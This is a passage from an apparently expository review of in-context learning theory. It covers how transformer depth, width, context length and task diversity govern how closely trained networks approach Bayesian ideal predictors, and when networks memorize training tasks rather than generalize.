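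With the single example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and a step size of 0.5, the slope goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the least-squares slope of 2. Stopping after a few steps therefore leaves the estimate closer to zero, somewhat as ridge regression does, which would explain why networks of two to four layers resemble ridge regression. If the example is noisy, and the noise variance and the prior variance of the slope are both 1, the Bayesian slope is 1. Every step after the first then makes the prediction worse, so a deep network needs smaller steps.

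Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculated what each extra layer contributes. They simplified the transformer by using linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning the comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and by reusing the same weights in every layer. In the simplest setting, where the inputs vary equally in all directions, training such a network with $L$ layers is equivalent to choosing the best step size for $L$ steps of gradient descent. Without noise, its final loss is

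$$\mathcal{L}_\star = \min_\gamma \int \rho(\lambda)\,\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{L}\Big)^{2L} d\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is how much the inputs in one prompt happen to vary along a given direction, and $\rho$ is the distribution of those values. Each step removes a fraction $\gamma\lambda/L$ of the remaining error in the weights along that direction. A loss of 1 is what a network would get by always predicting zero.

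Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples divided by the number of unknown weights. The average of $\lambda$ is 1 and the average of $\lambda^2$ is $1 + 1/\alpha$, so the loss of a single layer is $1 - 2\gamma + \gamma^2(1 + 1/\alpha)$. The best $\gamma$ brings this down to

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

Bordelon and colleagues print $(1+\alpha)^{-2}$ for this case, which doesn't follow from their formula. With unlimited depth, the loss is $\max(0,\, 1-\alpha)$. This is the Bayes risk, because a prompt with too few examples contains no information about a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the directions.

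With half as many examples as weights, one layer has a loss of 0.67 and the ideal 0.5. With equal numbers, the losses are 0.5 and 0. With nine times as many examples as weights, they are 0.1 and 0. Depth therefore helps most when the examples are only just sufficient to determine the weights. The formula gives these losses at $\alpha = 1$:

| Layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.273 |
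| 16 | 0.140 |
| 64 | 0.070 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

So a network approaches the ideal as it gets deeper, but slowly, since halving the loss takes about four times as many layers. The inputs in some prompts happen to vary little in certain directions, and gradient descent takes many steps to learn the weights in those directions.

Linear attention is a big simplification, but *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) reaches a similar result for ordinary attention with long prompts. When the prompt contains at least a few hundred examples, one suitably constructed layer carries out one gradient step almost exactly, and stacking layers repeats the step.

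### A shortcut that breaks when the inputs change

Bordelon and colleagues studied three kinds of training data. In the first, the inputs vary equally in all directions, as in the calculation above. In the second, they vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern of variation (the covariance) is the same in every prompt. In the third, the pattern rotates at random from one prompt to the next. For the first two kinds, whose covariance is fixed, depth stops helping as prompts become very long, because one layer is then enough to reduce the loss to zero.

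Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.25. In a very long prompt, a step of size 1 gives the first weight exactly, and a step of size 4 gives the second. If the variances never change, training will build both step sizes into one layer, which can then take both steps at once.

If the two variances then swap places, the step of size 4 overshoots and triples the error in the second weight. By Bordelon and colleagues' formula for the loss after such a change, the one-layer network's loss is 9.1, compared with 1.25 for always predicting zero. A two-layer network's loss is 81, because its second layer overshoots again. Extra layers can correct a small change in the covariance, but they increase the loss once the variance in some direction has more than doubled. When Bordelon and colleagues gradually rotated the covariance away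 from the one used in training, the loss rose at every depth they tried.

If the variances swap at random during training, no single pair of step sizes suits both arrangements, so the best this kind of network can do is use the same step size in both directions. In the example, the loss is 0.138 with one layer, 0.060 with two and 0.008 with four, whichever direction has the larger variance. Depth keeps helping even with unlimited context, and the network learns a general method.

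However, training doesn't necessarily make the best use of this depth. Two layers with different step sizes, 1 and then 4, would get both weights exactly right in either arrangement. Bordelon and colleagues let the step sizes differ between layers in one version of their model, but training kept them equal if they all started at zero.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) had already reported the same weakness in linear attention, which handled several kinds of change after training but not a change in the covariance of the inputs. Larger, nonlinear transformers did better. A similar shortcut exists for curves. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shallow but wide transformer can fit polynomials, and that greater accuracy doesn't require greater depth. The transformer computes powers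 of the input, then applies a correction based on how those powers vary across the training distribution. That correction is part of the network's weights, so it would presumably be wrong for a different distribution.

You can't tell from a training score whether a network has learned the shortcut or the general method. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a single layer of linear attention processes the same prompt several times before answering. Training with more passes moved it closer to a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results on unfamiliar data, even though its loss on familiar data was already zero.

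### Growing one resource at a time

When the covariance rotates between prompts, Bordelon and colleagues derive a law for how the loss depends on training time $t$, width $N$, depth $L$ and context length $P$. It applies when the variances fall off as a power law, so that a few directions account for most of the variation and a long tail accounts for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{a}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{b}{N^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{c}{P^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{d}{t^{\beta/(2+\beta)}}$$

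Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. The exponent $\nu$ describes how quickly the variances decrease, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the remaining signal shrinks as the learner fits more of the tail. In this model, width is the number of input features the network can use.

The four terms add up, so increasing one resource can reduce only that resource's term. For example, suppose $\beta$, $\nu$ and the constants are all 1, and training time and context are unlimited. A network with 4 layers and a width of 100 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Doubling the width reduces the loss to 0.255, and no width can bring it below 0.25. Doubling the depth instead reduces it to 0.135. Someone who tested only wider networks would see the loss level off and might take 0.25 for the best achievable, when the ideal is zero. In Bordelon and colleagues' experiments, the loss leveled off in this way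 when only width or only depth increased, but kept falling when both increased together.

The best shape for a given amount of computation keeps the width and depth terms in balance, which requires $L \propto N^\nu$. A network twice as wide should be twice as deep if $\nu$ is 1, and four times as deep if $\nu$ is 2. The right way to enlarge a network therefore depends on the data, and forecasts that use a single number for size will sometimes be wrong.

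Some details of the law are specific to the simplified model. When Bordelon and colleagues trained the separate parts of the attention layer instead of one combined matrix, the training-time exponent for $\beta = 1$ rose from 1/3 to 5/7, but the depth exponent stayed the same. They also found that depth still helped in transformers with ordinary attention.

### Faster than gradient descent

Full transformers make better use of their layers than the simplified model does. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs of 20 numbers. They fitted a separate readout to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. The predictions improved from layer to layer and ended up matching those of least squares.

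The improvement was much too fast for each layer to be taking one gradient step. It matched a version of Newton's method, which repeatedly refines an estimate of the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. With one unknown weight, each round of this method squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004. Gradient descent that halves the error at each step would need seven steps to match those three rounds. Each of the transformer's middle layers improved the estimate about as much as three rounds of Newton's method.

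Fu and colleagues also tried inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, choosing new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to solve these problems. The 12-layer transformer did about as well as 21 rounds of Newton's method. With one attention head, a width of 32 was enough to match least squares and smaller widths were not, so capacity can act as a threshold as well as a gradual limit.

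These comparisons don't establish the exact method, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network does something similar to Newton's method. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) explains why the method is hard to identify. A transformer's predictions on a nonlinear regression task moved layer by layer towards the exact solution. Five standard methods converge on that same solution, so the later layers resembled several of them at once. This uncertainty matters less for forecasting, since we can predict the solution a large network will approach without knowing which method it uses.

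### When the prior is more complicated

*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tested a 12-layer transformer on a prior with two peaks, which is less convenient than a normal distribution. The first of ten hidden weights was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a normal distribution. Before any examples, the Bayesian estimate of the first weight is zero, a value the weight never takes. As examples arrive, the estimate moves towards whichever value fits them better. The transformer's errors and implied weights matched those of the Bayesian estimator almost exactly for every number of examples. The transformer showed no sign of first choosing between 3 and −3 and then solving the problem on that basis.

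They also tested whether transformers are inherently biased towards simple functions. They trained some on functions made from waves of ten different frequencies. When all the frequencies were equally common in training, the network wasn't biased towards any of them. When low frequencies were more common, it was biased towards them after a few examples, but more examples corrected the bias. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the bias comes from the prior.

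Panwar and colleagues call these networks "high-capacity", meaning only that they are large enough for their task. Their results therefore show that a transformer can reach the ideal, but reveal little about how transformers approach it as they grow. For small networks, they conjecture that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that limited capacity allows. If so, Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer networks were performing about as well as their capacity allowed. Fu and colleagues cite a proof that one gradient step is optimal for a single layer of linear attention. The conjecture looks less likely for deeper transformers, given how far Fu and colleagues' transformers outperformed gradient descent.

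In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) separate the effect of depth from the effect of passing more information around. They fixed the total number of values a network could extract from the examples. A one-layer network had to choose all of them at once, while a deeper one could extract them one at a time. For normal priors, depth made no difference, and their trained networks all reached about the same loss. With a normal prior, the result of extracting one value doesn't change which value would be most useful to extract next. They assumed very long prompts and a fixed covariance, a setting in which Bordelon and colleagues also found one layer sufficient.

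Raj and Reddy then built a prior for which it does. Each task is a path through a tree with eight levels of branching, which makes 256 possible tasks. The sign of one weight determines the path's direction at the first branch, and therefore which weight matters next. A deep network can use the result of each query to choose the next one, but a one-layer network's queries must all be fixed in advance. At the noise level in their example, Raj and Reddy estimate that an adaptive strategy can follow the path for between five and six levels, while a good strategy with fixed queries loses it before the third.

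The deep networks learned to adapt, and they beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find. Raj and Reddy also recorded the choices a network made for one task and forced them on it during another. The loss rose sharply if the two tasks' paths through the tree split early and the substitution began in an early layer. It did not rise if the tasks were close together in the tree or the substitution began in a late layer.

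The deep networks still did worse than the adaptive strategy. Longer prompts and more powerful layers didn't explain the gap, so a failure of training is a likely explanation. The gap to the ideal strategy may be even larger, because the adaptive strategy is only a rule of thumb. Among these regression tasks, this is the clearest case of a network that was deep enough for a good solution but didn't fully find it.

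### Outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. There was no noise, so a few examples determined each polynomial completely. They then tested the networks on larger coefficients. These are the results for straight lines:

| Largest coefficient | Transformer's mean squared error |
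|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 27.06 |

Larger answers explain only part of the increase in error. With coefficients up to 10, always predicting zero would give an error of about 44, so the transformer had lost most of its advantage over ignoring the examples. Least squares remained exact throughout.

The transformer's design is part of the cause. A standard transformer rescales its internal values just before producing an answer, which limits how large the answer can be. Naim and colleagues trained a network without that final rescaling, but it failed in much the same way, with an error of 36 at the largest coefficients. They also found that when the new input was far outside the training range, attention in the network's first layer narrowed to the equivalent of fewer than two positions in the prompt. Forcing attention to spread out didn't help.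 Their networks were fairly small, and larger ones might do better, but a larger network with the final rescaling would still have a limit on the size of its answers.

This counts against the idea that the networks had learned least squares, but it isn't clear that it counts against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian predictor trained on the same data would give zero probability to any coefficient outside the range −1 to 1, so it would have no sensible answer to a prompt whose examples required one. Within the training range, least squares and the Bayesian predictor give the same answer whenever the examples determine the line, so a network's success there doesn't show which one it has learned.

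Larger networks do converge on the ideal in these experiments when a short, repeatable calculation can produce it and when training covers the kinds of variation that appear in the test. That is good evidence for the weak form of the forecast, and for the strong form within the range of the training data. Most of these networks also had an advantage that a language model may lack: they met newly drawn tasks throughout training, so they had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. (Raj and Reddy's tree, with its 256 tasks, is an exception.)

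## Which ideal: the tasks seen in training or the distribution behind them

Most training data contain a finite number of tasks, so a network could approach either of two ideals. One is the best predictor for those tasks. The other is the best predictor for the distribution they were drawn from, which also covers tasks absent from the training data.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose every urn in training is either 30% red or 80% red, and the two kinds are equally common. A network sees four draws with replacement from one urn, three of them red, and has to forecast the next draw. The chance of these draws is $0.3^3 \times 0.7 = 0.019$ from a 30% urn and $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.102$ from an 80% urn. The probability that the urn is 80% red is therefore 84%, and the probability that the next draw is red is $0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.3 = 0.72$.

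Now suppose a factory made these urns by picking each proportion of red at random between 0 and 1. Someone who knows how the factory works but has no list of its urns should start from a uniform prior, which gives an answer of $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67$.

Wurgaft and colleagues call these the memorizing predictor, $M$, and the generalizing predictor, $G$. With training tasks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D$ and a context $c$, the forecasts for the next observation $y$ are

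$$M(y \mid c) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(\theta_d \mid c)\, p(y \mid \theta_d), \qquad G(y \mid c) = \int p(\theta \mid c)\, p(y \mid \theta)\, d\theta$$

Both are posterior predictives, and only their priors differ. The number of tasks $D$ is the task diversity.

The memorizing predictor is better on familiar urns. If 16 of 20 draws from an urn that is 80% red are red, it gives a probability of 0.80 that the next draw is red, while the generalizing predictor gives 0.77. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) shows that this advantage is general. The number of draws needed to recognize one of $D$ familiar urns grows only with the logarithm of $D$, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. The generalizing predictor has to estimate the urn's contents from the draws alone, so its error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of draws.

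A new urn that is 50% red reverses the ranking. These are the forecasts when exactly half of the draws so far are red:

| Draws | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Neither training urn is right, but the 30% urn fits slightly better. Each pair of one red and one non-red ball multiplies the odds in that urn's favour by $0.21/0.16$, or about 1.3. More evidence therefore makes the memorizing predictor more confident and less accurate. The one-layer regression networks with a fixed covariance built in had a similar weakness.

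Cagnetta and Christensen prefer "specialised" to "memorizing" because this predictor stores tasks, not individual training sequences. The distinction is fair, since the predictor handles new sequences from a familiar urn very well. An ordinary test on held-out data from the same tasks therefore won't reveal the problem.

The training objective favours the memorizing predictor, because training draws its tasks from the list. Taken literally, the forecast is that a network with unlimited resources will get the 50% urn wrong.

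### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a different result in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a fixed list of regression tasks from a normal distribution and trained transformers on that list alone. Each task was a set of eight hidden weights, and each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression. The memorizing predictor averages the listed sets of weights, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better.

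With up to about 64 training tasks, the main network, which had eight layers, matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the network moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor did. It became clearly better than that predictor on new tasks but did worse on the training tasks, for which the memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal. The network therefore solved new tasks well partly because it had not minimized its training loss.

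To test whether too little training explained this, Raventós and colleagues trained the networks on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to it when the number was above. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not shift that network's threshold.

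Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network was just remembering the tasks imprecisely. They blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each listed task with a cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better. The threshold also rose only modestly with the size of the problem, to roughly 33,000 tasks for 16 inputs and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Something in training seemed to favour the general method, but they could say only that it resembled regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions.

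### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula puts that pressure into mathematical terms. They tested it on three kinds of task:

- In the urn task, the network predicts the next ball from an urn with 8 to 16 types of ball.
- In the regression task, it predicts the next answer from noisy examples, as in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues.
- In the classification task, it sees a series of noisy items labelled 0 or 1, then another noisy version of one of them, and has to supply the label. The memorizing predictor uses labels learned in training, while the generalizing predictor copies the label of the closest match in the prompt.

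For each setting they trained 11 networks, with task diversity ranging from 4 to 4,096, and compared each network's outputs with both predictors throughout training. They scored each network from 0 (matches the generalizing predictor) to 1 (matches the memorizing one). In the example with three red draws out of four, a network that answered 0.70 would score 0.6. Except for a short period at the start of training, the two predictors accounted for most of the networks' behaviour in all three settings.

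The next step is to treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses and work out how a Bayesian would divide belief between them after $N$ training steps. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses explain the data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

An ideal learner would count every training sequence in full. After $N$ sequences, its evidence for the memorizing predictor would be $N \Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower that predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. Networks learn less from each additional sequence. Their loss typically falls as a power law, with the reducible loss remaining after $n$ steps proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Summing this over $N$ steps gives an effective amount of evidence proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$.

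For the prior, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks favour simple solutions. They estimate the complexity $K$ of each predictor by compressing its computer code, together with any data it needs, and counting the bits. The memorizing predictor needs the whole list of tasks, so its $K$ grows with $D$. Its prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty on complexity. The log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are then

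$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2 \,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$$

The first term is the loss term and the second is the complexity term. The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two forecasts, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing predictor. The weights are equal at $\eta = 0$, and the memorizing predictor gets 88% of the weight at $\eta = 2$.

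Wurgaft and colleagues used one set of values for the fitted parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across all 11 training runs in a setting, and held back a fifth of the combinations of training time and task diversity to test the fit. They repeated this on 72 maps with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the formula explains, was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. An earlier method that fits the mixture separately at each point would need more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

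The fit is impressive, but the derivation is less exact. The constant $\gamma$ absorbs a predictor's average loss, even though that loss differs between the two predictors and changes with the number of tasks. The formula is probably best understood as a well-motivated curve with a good record. Its three parameters must also be refitted for each map. Someone who has fitted them to one network can forecast its behavior with more tasks or training, but needs an extra assumption about $\beta$ to forecast the behavior of a wider network.

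### Why generalization can fade

The memorizing predictor takes over when $\eta$ passes zero. Writing $\Delta K^\beta$ for the whole complexity term, this happens at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

For illustration, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the loss gap be 0.1 and the complexity term be 20. Then $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 20$, and the crossover comes at 40,000 steps. The network generalizes until then because the complexity term is larger, and memorizes once the accumulated evidence exceeds it. The weight on the memorizing predictor rises fairly quickly, from 27% at 36,100 steps to 73% at 44,100.

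If doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the loss gap, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps, 16 times later. A researcher who stopped training at 100,000 steps would see that the network trained on fewer tasks had lost its ability to handle new ones, while the other seemed to have kept it permanently. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found might just be the number of tasks above which the crossover would come after the experiment ends.

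Wurgaft and colleagues looked for these late crossovers by training networks for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512. Generalization did fade, and the time it took grew faster than the number of tasks. The last two crossovers did not fit the predicted curve because movement towards memorization slowed. In ordinary runs, some networks also stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts that they move all the way from one to the other. Gradually reducing the size of the weight updates sometimes helped. In one regression setting, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

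Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same fading in two-layer networks. With 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks fell almost to the level of ridge regression and then rose again. With 362 or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics suited to neural networks. After $n$ samples, the log odds in favour of the simpler solution are approximately

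$$\Delta\lambda \,\log n \;-\; \Delta L \; n$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in the two solutions' effective number of parameters. The advantage of simplicity grows with $\log n$, but the cost of inaccuracy grows with $n$ and so must eventually exceed it. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a difference of 10 effective parameters, this happens after about 9,100 samples.

This version has the advantage that researchers can estimate complexity from the trained network by checking how much its loss rises when they slightly disturb its weights. Carroll and colleagues found that the complexity of memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. However, it levelled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that those networks had learned the memorizing predictor incompletely. The theory also implies that ridge regression always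 fades eventually, but they did not see this with long lists of tasks and left the reason open.

Cagnetta and Christensen make a similar prediction for the urn task with no fitted parameters. With $D$ urns and $K$ types of ball, the memorizing predictor requires about $DK$ numbers, which the network has to estimate from $N$ training sequences of $T$ draws each. Even a learner that uses the data perfectly has an excess loss of about

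$$\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

The general rule, which adds one to the count of each type of ball, takes at most $K^2$ numbers to learn, however many urns there are. So when there are enough urns, the network learns the general rule first, then replaces it with the specialised solution once it has seen well over $DK$ draws in training. In their experiments with one-layer transformers, the error on new urns fell and then rose at about the predicted points. They conclude that the general rule inevitably fades as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

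### Larger networks memorize more

Capacity is one such limit, and relaxing it favours the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the networks' feedforward layers, which process each position separately, from 32 to 512. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, so the penalty on complexity seems to be weaker in larger networks. In the example with a crossover at 40,000 steps, a wider network with half the complexity term would reach the crossover at 10,000 steps and so would predict well on new urns for less of its training.

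This complicates the forecast that larger networks approach the ideal. They approach the ideal for their training tasks, but that can take them further from the ideal for new ones. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for their small network, which had four layers and half the width, and between 16,384 and 32,768 for their main network. When both networks train on 8,192 tasks, therefore, more training moves the small one closer to ridge regression, the ideal for new tasks, and the large one further from it.

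Raventós and colleagues found that widening the small network raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no effect. Increasing weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. That fits the idea of a penalty on complexity, though the networks with more weight decay also performed worse.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, help explain why some networks never seem to memorize. Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, none of them hidden, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next state. They found two thresholds.

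At about 94 chains, the outcome depends on which of two parts of the network predicts better early in training. One part learns to count which states follow which, and the other learns to recognize familiar chains. The better early predictor gets more influence over the output, which slows the other's learning. Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how fast each part learned. When they slowed the part that counts transitions, the network needed about twice as many chains to generalize. When they sped up memorization by identifying each chain for the network, it needed about ten times as many.

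The other threshold, at about 7,000 chains, appears to come from the network's limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes later, and the delay before it memorizes grows steeply as the number of chains approaches 7,000. Above that number, the researchers expect generalization to last however long training continues. They inferred this from the trend in the delays and did not observe it directly, but the falling share of chains that networks memorized gave a similar estimate of about 5,000.

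They then built a simplified model of the memorizing circuit to see which parts of the network set this limit. The circuit summarizes the prompt in a vector that identifies the chain, and later layers turn the vector into a forecast. The number of chains it could usefully store grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector, until the vector was big enough to hold a chain's full table of probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut the number of chains tenfold. A modest increase in a network's size could therefore greatly increase how many tasks it can memorize.

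### The order in which resources grow

Since task diversity, training time and capacity pull in different directions, the behaviour of a network with "unlimited resources" depends on how it gets them. These are three of the possibilities:

| What grows without limit | What stays fixed | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | A list of tasks that the network has the capacity to store | Memorizing |
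| Training time | A list too long for the network to store | Generalizing |
| Number of tasks | Training time and network size | Generalizing |

If Gibson and colleagues are right, their two-layer network, trained on a list of 10,000 Markov chains, would keep generalizing however long it trained, while a much larger network would generalize for a while and then memorize the chains. A longer list could restore generalization in the larger network.

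As Carroll and colleagues note, the memorizing predictor approaches ridge regression on any fixed prompt as the list of tasks grows, because the list eventually covers the distribution. With an infinite list, it wouldn't matter which predictor a network had learned. But the list may have to be enormous before the two are close. Raventós and colleagues found that, even with about a million tasks, the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as the number of inputs rose from 8 to 32, while the trained networks stayed close to it. Longer prompts also require a longer list, since they can reveal smaller differences between a new task and the nearest familiar one.

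In practice all of these resources grow together, so their relative growth rates matter more than any limit. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, the balance between the two predictors depends on the number of training draws divided by $DK$. If the number of sequences and the number of urns both double, this ratio stays the same. If the data grow faster than the variety of tasks, the network specializes. To predict how a larger model will treat an unfamiliar task, we would therefore need to know how quickly its developers are adding new kinds of task, as well as how much bigger it is.

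### Is the generalizing network Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues describe networks above the threshold as non-Bayesian because they depart from the memorizing predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the networks are Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalizing predictor is optimal for the wider distribution, and choosing it can also be optimal for a learner that starts with a preference for simple solutions and learns slowly from data.

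Much of this disagreement is about the word "Bayesian". Both sides accept that the networks sometimes fail to minimize their training loss and do better on new tasks as a result. The version with a simplicity prior is more useful for forecasting because it predicts when the behaviour should change. A theorist could choose the prior after seeing the results, but this one did well on the combinations of training time and task diversity that Wurgaft and colleagues had held out.

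They also differ on what more training does above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues report that it only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks were approaching both predictors, and the memorizing one faster. These findings are compatible, because a network that is still becoming more accurate can approach two similar predictors at once. But Wurgaft and colleagues made their comparison with a few hundred tasks, and Raventós and colleagues' main threshold was above 16,000, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Raventós and colleagues' networks would eventually have memorized.

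*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason to expect simplicity. You can compress a sequence by predicting each item from the earlier ones and using fewer bits for items you thought likely. The total number of bits equals the loss that language models minimize in training. A learner can keep this total low only by finding the pattern after a few items, which is easier if the pattern is simple. Training on next-item prediction therefore rewards both accuracy and simplicity in whatever the network infers from a prompt.

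The memorizing predictor encodes four draws from an urn, three red and then one of another colour, in 4.0 bits, and the generalizing predictor uses 4.3. For 20 draws from the new urn, half of them red, the memorizing predictor uses 23.4 bits and the generalizing predictor 21.9. Which predictor gives the shorter code again depends on which urns the network will be given. Elmoznino and colleagues' argument is about the simplicity of what a network infers from each prompt, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' prior is about that of the strategy stored in its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues' argument depends on training data varied enough to prevent the network from memorizing particular datasets, and they found that current methods can still fail on new tasks.

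Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their account. It has only two predictors, but the Markov chain networks used four strategies, because they could either memorize or generalize, using the frequencies of either single states or pairs. Adding predictors looks feasible, though each would need its own complexity estimate. Applying the account to a language model would be harder, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data or an agreed way to count them. Goals present a similar difficulty, since several can fit the same training data.

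Compressed file size is a crude measure of what is simple for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the formula worked only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the estimated size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

They fitted and checked the formula on sequences from the training tasks. It predicts how a network will mix its two strategies for the 30% and 80% urns. They did not test whether the same mixture describes the network's answers about a 50% urn, leaving that to future work.

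## Longer context: more examples do not close the gap

More examples also improve the ideal predictor, so when a model's error falls as its prompt grows, the gap between the two could be narrowing or, by some measures, widening.

### What another example is worth

On average, a Bayesian learner can't do worse after seeing another example, because it could ignore the example and repeat its earlier forecast. Usually it does better, but each example helps less than the one before. In the regression problem where the slope and the noise both have a variance of 1, the Bayes risk after $n$ examples at $x = 1$ is $1/(n+1)$. The second example reduces it from 0.5 to 0.33, while the fiftieth reduces it from 0.0200 to 0.0196.

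A small excess risk therefore matters more in long prompts, where the network needs many more examples to match the Bayesian's error. Suppose a network's excess risk is 0.01 at every length, so the two error curves would almost touch on a graph. After one example the Bayesian's error is 0.5 and the network's is 0.51, which hardly matters. But the Bayesian reaches an error of 0.02 after 49 examples, and the network needs 99, because the Bayes risk has to fall to 0.01 before the network's total error is 0.02.

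Some kinds of context become more useful as the learner sees more examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) calculates how many examples a task description is worth for a task with five hidden weights. A precise description of all five is worth 106 examples at the start and 103 after the learner has seen 100. A description of only three is worth 3.2 examples at the start, because nearly all the error comes from the other two weights. It is worth 44 after 100 examples, when the learner has mostly learned those two.

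More examples are sure to help only if the learner's prior covers the task, which the memorizing predictor's did not for the half-red urn.

### Measuring the gap in examples

Most comparisons of transformers with the Bayesian ideal report differences in error. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, instead counted how many examples each needed to reach the same error. Their task, like one Panwar and colleagues used, involves functions made from waves. For each prompt, they picked a number of frequencies from 1 to 10, drew the waves' weights from a normal distribution, and generated noisy points from the resulting function. The learner has to work out both the number of frequencies and the weights.

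They trained a separate 12-layer transformer, built like the 2019 language model GPT-2, for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength. They trained the networks on prompts of 50 examples and tested them on prompts of up to 100. The ideal method for this task is Bayesian model averaging, which fits a ridge regression for each of the ten possible numbers of frequencies and averages the predictions, weighting each by how likely its number is.

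To set comparable targets in all nine settings, Joo and Klabjan ranked each transformer's errors at different prompt lengths from worst to best. A target at the 0.3 quantile is better than 30% of those results, and one at the 0.99 quantile is close to the transformer's best. Up to the 0.3 quantile, which took 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most about 1.1 times as many examples as the Bayesian. The ratio rose to about 1.2 at the 0.7 quantile and 1.45 at the 0.99 quantile.

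These ratios probably understate the gap, because every target was one that the transformer eventually reached. Accuracies that only the Bayesian reached don't count.

Joo and Klabjan found the opposite pattern with three simpler statistical methods, each of which chooses one number of frequencies and ignores the other possible numbers. For easy targets, the transformer was at least as efficient as all three in every setting, since a few examples are not enough to choose well. For hard targets, all three overtook it. In about a fifth of the settings, the transformer missed the hardest targets even when allowed three times as many examples as the best method needed, although the 100-example limit may have stopped it sooner.

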